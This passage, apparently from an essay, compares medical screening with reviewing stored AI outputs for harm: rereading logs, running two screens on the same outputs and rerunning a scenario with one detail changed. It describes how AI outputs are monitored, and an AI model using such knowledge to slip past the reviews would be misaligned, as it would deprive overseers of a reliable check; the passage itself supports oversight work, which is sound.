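AI outputs are much easier to re-examine than patients. Finding one bleed after a negative early scan takes 658 lumbar punctures, each of which puts a needle in someone's back and risks complications. Rereading 658 outputs costs $658 at the $1 per review assumed earlier and physically hurts nobody, although it may intrude on people's privacy. A stored log is also unchanged a year later, when reviewers may have better tools, whereas blood in the head fades within hours.

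Comparing two screens is easier for the same reason. MASAI needed two groups of women because nobody can screen the same woman under both systems and see what each would miss. An operator can run both screens on the same million outputs and send reviewers only the cases where they disagree. If one screen catches 80 harmful outputs and the other catches 85, the operator can see which ones differ and doesn't have to wonder whether one group happened to contain more harm. The Dutch study of hybrid reading did this with stored mammograms, but it couldn't order biopsies for women who hadn't been recalled at the time.

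An operator can also repeat a situation with one detail changed, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra similar tasks with different stated purposes. A doctor can't observe the same patient's headache both with and without an aneurysm. Repeating a conversation doesn't help when the missing fact is about the user, because rerunning the toxin conversation gives no more information about who asked.
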